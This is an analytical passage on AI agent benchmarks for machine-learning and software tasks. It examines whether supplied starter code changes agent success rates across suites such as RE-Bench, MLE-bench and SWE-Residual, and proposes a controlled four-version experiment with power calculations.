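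| Tasks | Code supplied? | Human time used | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Yes | 8 hours | 22% | 19% |
| MLE-bench, low complexity | No | 1 hour | 63% | 55% |
| MLE-bench, medium | No | 4.5 hours | 32% | 22% |
| MLE-bench, high | No | 20 hours | 11% | 22% |
| MLE-bench, all 75 contests | No | As above | 37% | 32% |

o3 falls slightly short of the prediction on both suites, by about 0.2 in log-odds each time. On these assumptions, almost nothing remains for supplied code to explain. Changing the slope to 0.77 or 1.0 moves the prediction for MLE-bench by only a point or two.

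Other assumptions matter much more. The MLE-bench times are how long a person takes to reach a sensible solution, while the actual figures are medal rates. If a medal takes a person three times as long, the prediction for all 75 contests drops to 20%, so o3 would be doing much better than predicted when it has no starter code. On the other hand, o3 won its medals in AIRA-dojo, a scaffold suited to Kaggle contests. GPT-4o won about half as many medals in the general-purpose OpenHands as in AIDE. If o3's medal rate fell by the same proportion, it would be about 16%, below both predictions.

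The RE-Bench row is also not a fully independent check, because its seven tasks were among the 170 that Kwa and colleagues used to estimate o3's horizon. So the comparison shows that a 13-point difference in favor of the no-code suite is about what task length would produce, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

PaperBench is harder to include because it reports partial credit. A time horizon of about 39 minutes implies that o1 would fully replicate roughly 3% of papers that take an expert 40 hours, but its 24.4% score on PaperBench can't be used to check that prediction.

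### Human time depends on the supplied code too

Adjusting for human time complicates the comparison because starter code saves people time too. If a baseline cuts an engineer's work from eight hours to four, the version with the baseline counts as an easier task under the formula. The remaining *g* then measures only the help that agents get beyond what people get. This is the right quantity for testing the strong claim that agents are specifically weak at building, but not for deciding whether to give an agent a baseline.

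Supplied code can also lengthen the human time, since a newcomer has to read it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. With a gap that large, an agent predicted to have a 50% chance of success on a task based on the contractor's time would have a predicted chance of 80% to 92% based on the maintainer's. Agents' actual results agreed better with the contractors' times. A fair comparison therefore has to time people who are as new to the code as the agent is.

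Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily for shorter and longer tasks. This affects how to interpret the steep fall in performance on AutoExperiment when a second function was missing. If a person can write one or two short functions in less than half an hour, the longer task should be scarcely harder, and the fall needs another explanation. If reading the paper and codebase pushes both versions past half an hour, difficulty should rise steadily with the extra time.

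Tasks of equal length can also differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work that tests often lack, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents also struggled in their study when they had no clear feedback. A gap that remains after adjusting for task length could therefore come from differences in feedback.

METR may already have much of the data for a better estimate. Its tasks include writing a script to transform data files, which takes people about an hour, and speeding up an existing trading simulator, which takes them eight hours. Agents attempt both in the same scaffold. METR could label each task by the code it supplies and add *g* to the fitted formula. Outsiders can't easily do this, because METR keeps most of the task contents private to stop models from training on them.

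### The same model and scaffold on both kinds of suite

Several models have results on both kinds of suite in the same or nearly the same scaffold. GPT-4o in MLAB won medals in 0.8% of its MLE-bench attempts and closed 5.4% of the gap to the top human entry on MLRC-Bench. In a scaffold with similar tools, it restored 35.3% of single functions on AutoExperiment. The figures are higher on the two suites that supply code, but each suite measures a different achievement.

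*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) has a newer and cleaner pair of results. It tested three models on ten MLE-bench contests and on KernelBench, where the agent must write a GPU program that does the same job as a supplied one, but faster. Without added memory, the agents scored 70.5, 86.1 and 93.2 on the contests, where 100 is the gold-medal threshold. On KernelBench, their average speedups were 1.17, 1.46 and 2.16. Stronger models did better on both, but the two scores have no common unit, so they don't show which kind of work the models did better.

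Results for Claude Opus 4.5 vary even among suites that supply code. The model matched the average professional in 62% of METR's RE-Bench runs, but in Claude Code it seems not to have beaten any baseline on ResearchGym. In Claude Code it also completed 11.0% of the FeatureBench tasks, which require new features. Using RE-Bench to represent improving code and FeatureBench to represent building it would therefore show a large gap, but replacing RE-Bench with ResearchGym would eliminate or reverse that gap.

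The next table compares the headline gap with some effects of changing only the scaffold. It uses log-odds to make the rows comparable, since an 8-point rise from 1% to 9% is a bigger change than one from 42% to 50%.

| What changes | Lower rate | Higher rate | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline gap: o1-preview on MLE-bench, Claude 3 Opus on MLAgentBench | 16.9% | 37.5% | 1.1 |
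| Tasks five times shorter, at the assumed slope | 20% | 50% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o on MLE-bench: MLAB to AIDE | 0.8% | 8.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo on MLAgentBench: AutoGPT to MLAB | 2.9% | 26.0% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o on AutoExperiment: fixed steps to free interaction | 8.3% | 35.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 on DeltaML-Bench: standard scaffold to tree search | 9.4% | 33.9% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench: best other entry to Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | 1.6 |
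| o3-mini on AutoExperiment: fixed steps to free interaction | 27.8% | 33.3% | 0.3 |

All but one of the scaffold effects are larger than the headline gap. However, they include some of the largest on record, so they show how much a scaffold can help rather than its usual effect. On AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4o's gain to debugging. Agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, and 18.6% of all runs recovered from a crash and ended with correct code.

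Scaffolds seem to matter less for the strongest recent models. Brilliantov and colleagues found that elaborate scaffolds gave those models no significant benefit, and Zou and colleagues found only modest differences between search strategies. A comparison of building and improving that used late-2026 models would therefore be less affected by scaffold differences, as long as both kinds of task let the agent run its code.

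A scaffold's advantage can also depend on the suite, but the simple model gives each agent a single *a* for all suites. *EvoMaster* (2026) reports that the agent of that name scored 74.4% on PaperBench's code-only variant, compared with 49.1% for Codex. On PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve a language model by further training, Codex scored 15.9% and EvoMaster 13.8%. In an experiment with only one scaffold, such a match between scaffold and suite could be mistaken for an effect of starter code.

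### Measuring every suite against people

Scores are more comparable on the normalized scale used earlier, where a person's result is 100%. Three suites have the figures needed to use this scale for models from late 2024 to mid-2025.

| Suite and agent | Code supplied? | Agent's result | Human result | Agent's share of the human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-speed task, Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 3x speedup | 4x in 4–8 hours | 79% (log scale) |
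| PaperBench, o1 on three papers | No | 26.6% | 41.4% in 48 hours | 64% |
| MLRC-Bench, gemini-exp-1206 | Yes | 25.0% above the baseline | 281% above it, by the top entries | 9% |

The raw figures for PaperBench and MLRC-Bench are nearly the same, at 26.6% and 25.0%. Relative to human performance, the agent did about seven times as well on PaperBench as on MLRC-Bench, and PaperBench, which supplies no code, falls between the two suites that do.

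The human baselines still reflect unequal effort. MLRC-Bench compares the agent with competition winners, who could work for much longer than the agent's five hours, while PaperBench uses the best of three human attempts. The ranking of the suites also depends on the time limit, because o1 was ahead of the people on PaperBench for about the first 24 hours. With a 12-hour limit, o1's share of the human score would exceed 100%, and PaperBench, which supplies no code, would rank first.

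For newer models, the best available measure is how often the agent beats a typical person. On RE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's figure is 62%. On 14 MLE-bench contests, Brilliantov and colleagues' single-session agent, using GLM 5.2, beat 66.5% of the human entries on average. These figures suggest no disadvantage for building from scratch, but they come from different models, and many Kaggle entrants are less skilled or less committed than RE-Bench's paid professionals. The contest teams could also work for as long as a contest was open, while the agent had 24 hours. *Pro² Agent* shows that more time helps even a strong system, whose medal rate rose from 70.7% after 24 hours to about five points higher after 48.

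A pass mark can change which of two agents ranks higher on the same tasks. *MLE-World* (2026) compares AIDE with a variant called Fusion on 17 contests. AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its runs and Fusion in 5.9%. But Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its average position on the human leaderboard was 10.4 percentile points higher. In one contest, a submission that scored 0.99996 out of 1 beat 87.7% of the field but won no medal, because 150 teams had a perfect score.

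The same thing could happen between supplied-code and no-code tasks. If agents without code often fail to submit but do well when they do submit, a gold-medal rate will miss most of the disadvantage of starting from nothing, while an average percentile that counts failures as zero will include it. *Praxist* (2026) counts missing results as no medal, and avoids comparing its scores with the public leaderboard because the entries there follow different rules.

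### Studies that change the starting point

A few studies from 2026 keep the task fixed and change what the agent starts with. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct, although its tasks come from general software. Three cheaper models first attempted tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and the study kept 198 attempts that the models had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. Five stronger agents then worked on each task twice, once from the original starting point and once from the flawed attempt, with the same request and tests.

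Success fell when agents inherited the earlier work, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench, even though the median inherited DeepSWE attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. One agent looked through the inherited changes, ran the visible tests and submitted without editing a file. The same agent had passed the 11 tests that were still failing when it worked from the original starting point.

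Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agents assumed the existing code defined the job instead of checking it against the request. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. So *g* can be strongly negative when the supplied code looks finished.

A baseline on RE-Bench or MLRC-Bench is different because the agent is told that it needs improving and can usually see a score. Both differences should reduce acceptance bias. The original starting point on DeepSWE was already a full code repository, so the experiment compares a clean codebase with a flawed attempt, not an empty folder with a working baseline.

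Research on machine-learning agents has mostly tested whether agents benefit from their own earlier work. In *AgentGA* (2026), which uses Kaggle contests with tabular data, agents that inherited selected earlier work did best, those that always started from scratch came second, and a single long-lived agent came last. Brilliantov and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single long session did best and that starting again did about as well as building on earlier programs. The two studies used different tasks, models and scaffolds, so either ranking may hold only in its own setting.

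*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) let five agents keep their work while moving through related tasks in nine families. Their earlier work helped them reach good solutions sooner on average, but sticking to old choices could erase the benefit. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage after controlling for the number of candidate solutions and when the first one appeared.

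Agents can benefit from written advice as well as code. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that its system won medals in 40.9% of 22 contests when it started without accumulated skills, and in 77.3% after building a library of them. The higher figure comes from a multi-phase campaign, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

The table collects the comparisons that bear most directly on the supplied-code effect.

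| Comparison | Direction of the gap | Held constant | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench, all tasks | Better without a baseline for five of seven models | Model, scaffold, success rule | Hardly at all; the two sets of tasks differ |
| MLAgentBench, the two mixed categories | Better with a baseline | The same, plus the broad type of task | A little; only two no-code tasks |
| o3 on RE-Bench and MLE-bench | Almost none after allowing for length | Model and, roughly, human time | A little; assumed times, different scaffolds and bars |
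| AutoExperiment, one or two functions missing | Worse with less code | Model, scaffold, papers, pass rule | Well for the direction; little for any excess over the added work |
| Brilliantov and colleagues, restarting or continuing | No significant difference | Model, contests, hardware, hours | Fairly well, but only for the agent's own code |
| *AgentGA*, inheriting or restarting | Better with earlier work | Contests and basic agent design | Fairly well for tabular contests |
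| *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* | Better with earlier work on average | Agent, task families, budget | Moderately; the advantage mostly shrank under controls |
| *SWE-Residual*, original start or flawed attempt | Worse with the attempt | Agent, request, hidden tests | Well for flawed code that looks finished; little for baselines |

The best-controlled comparisons differ in the direction of the gap, probably because the supplied code ranges from a research program that is complete except for one missing part to a flawed attempt that looks finished. Using a single *g* for all starter code is therefore too simple. None of the eight comparisons tests an agent on the same machine-learning task both from an empty folder and from a working program written by an expert.

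### The missing experiment

Researchers could run that comparison with existing tasks. Each task would have four versions.

| Starting point | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| No code | The data, instructions and scoring function |
| Skeleton | The same, plus files and named functions with empty bodies |
| Weak baseline | The same, plus a simple program that runs and produces a valid result |
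| Strong baseline | The same, plus a program close to the best known method |

Comparing results with no code to results with the skeleton shows how much it helps to know the structure and formats. The weak baseline adds a program that runs, and the strong baseline adds a good method but also the risk that the agent stays too close to it. The strong baseline could often be the original authors' program, which *FrontierCS 2* already uses as its reference solution.

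Success must mean the same absolute score in all four versions, and that score should be higher than the strong baseline's so that an agent can't pass by submitting the supplied code unchanged. The researchers should also publish the full scores, since a high threshold would hide improvements below it. All versions need the same scoring function, the same limits on hours and experiments, and the same written description of both baseline methods. Without that description, the supplied code would also give the agent an idea it might not have had.

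Each version would run in two scaffolds, such as a single coding session and a tree search like AIDE's, so the four starting points would give eight combinations per task.

The textbook formula for comparing two success rates gives a first estimate of the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, each starting point needs

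$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

runs, or 1,540 for all four if the researchers pool the scaffolds. To detect the difference within each scaffold separately, they would need about 3,080.

The formula treats every run as independent, but repeated runs on one task often succeed or fail together, as they did in METR's data. A tenth run on the same task therefore often adds little information. To account for this, *The Code of Theseus* (2026), a study of agents rebuilding software libraries, averages all runs on a library and counts the library as one observation.

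With tasks as the unit, the number of tasks needed is

$$K = \frac{7.85\,(\tau^2 + 2v/m)}{0.10^2}$$

where *m* is the number of runs per task from each starting point, *v* is the random variation between those runs, and τ measures how much the true effect of the code differs between tasks. Suppose τ is 0.3, so that code often helps one task by 30 points more than another, and *v* is 0.10. Both values are guesses that a pilot study should replace.

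| Runs per task from each start | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one per scaffold) | 150 | 1,200 |
| 4 (two per scaffold) | 110 | 1,760 |
| 8 (four per scaffold) | 91 | 2,912 |
| Unlimited | 71 | – |

Adding tasks therefore improves the comparison more than adding repeats. A study using MLE-bench's 75 contests, with four runs from each starting point, could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points. One using the nine MLAgentBench tasks with a working baseline could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 points or more, which is adequate for a pilot study but not for settling the question.

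AutoExperiment may be a faster alternative, since a GPT-4o run took just over 11 minutes, and removing five functions at a time yields 275,990 possible tasks. But those tasks all come from four papers, so even thousands of runs would be weak evidence of how agents perform on a fifth paper. MLE-bench tasks are more varied but need far more compute. At 24 hours and one GPU per run, 1,200 runs would take 28,800 GPU-hours, about five times as much as a standard evaluation with three runs per contest.

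Timing people would be harder still. Anyone who attempts a task from one starting point learns things that would help them from another, so each version needs different people. If two people each spent eight hours on every version, 30 tasks with four versions each would take 1,920 hours. That is less than the 2,529 hours of human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used.

The human times are needed to tell the strong form of the claim from the weak one. Suppose the weak baseline halves the time people need. At the assumed slope, an agent's success rate should rise from 40% with no code to about 55% with the baseline for that reason alone. A gain of 15 points would then fit the weak form, and only a clearly larger gain would be evidence that agents have a special difficulty with building from scratch.
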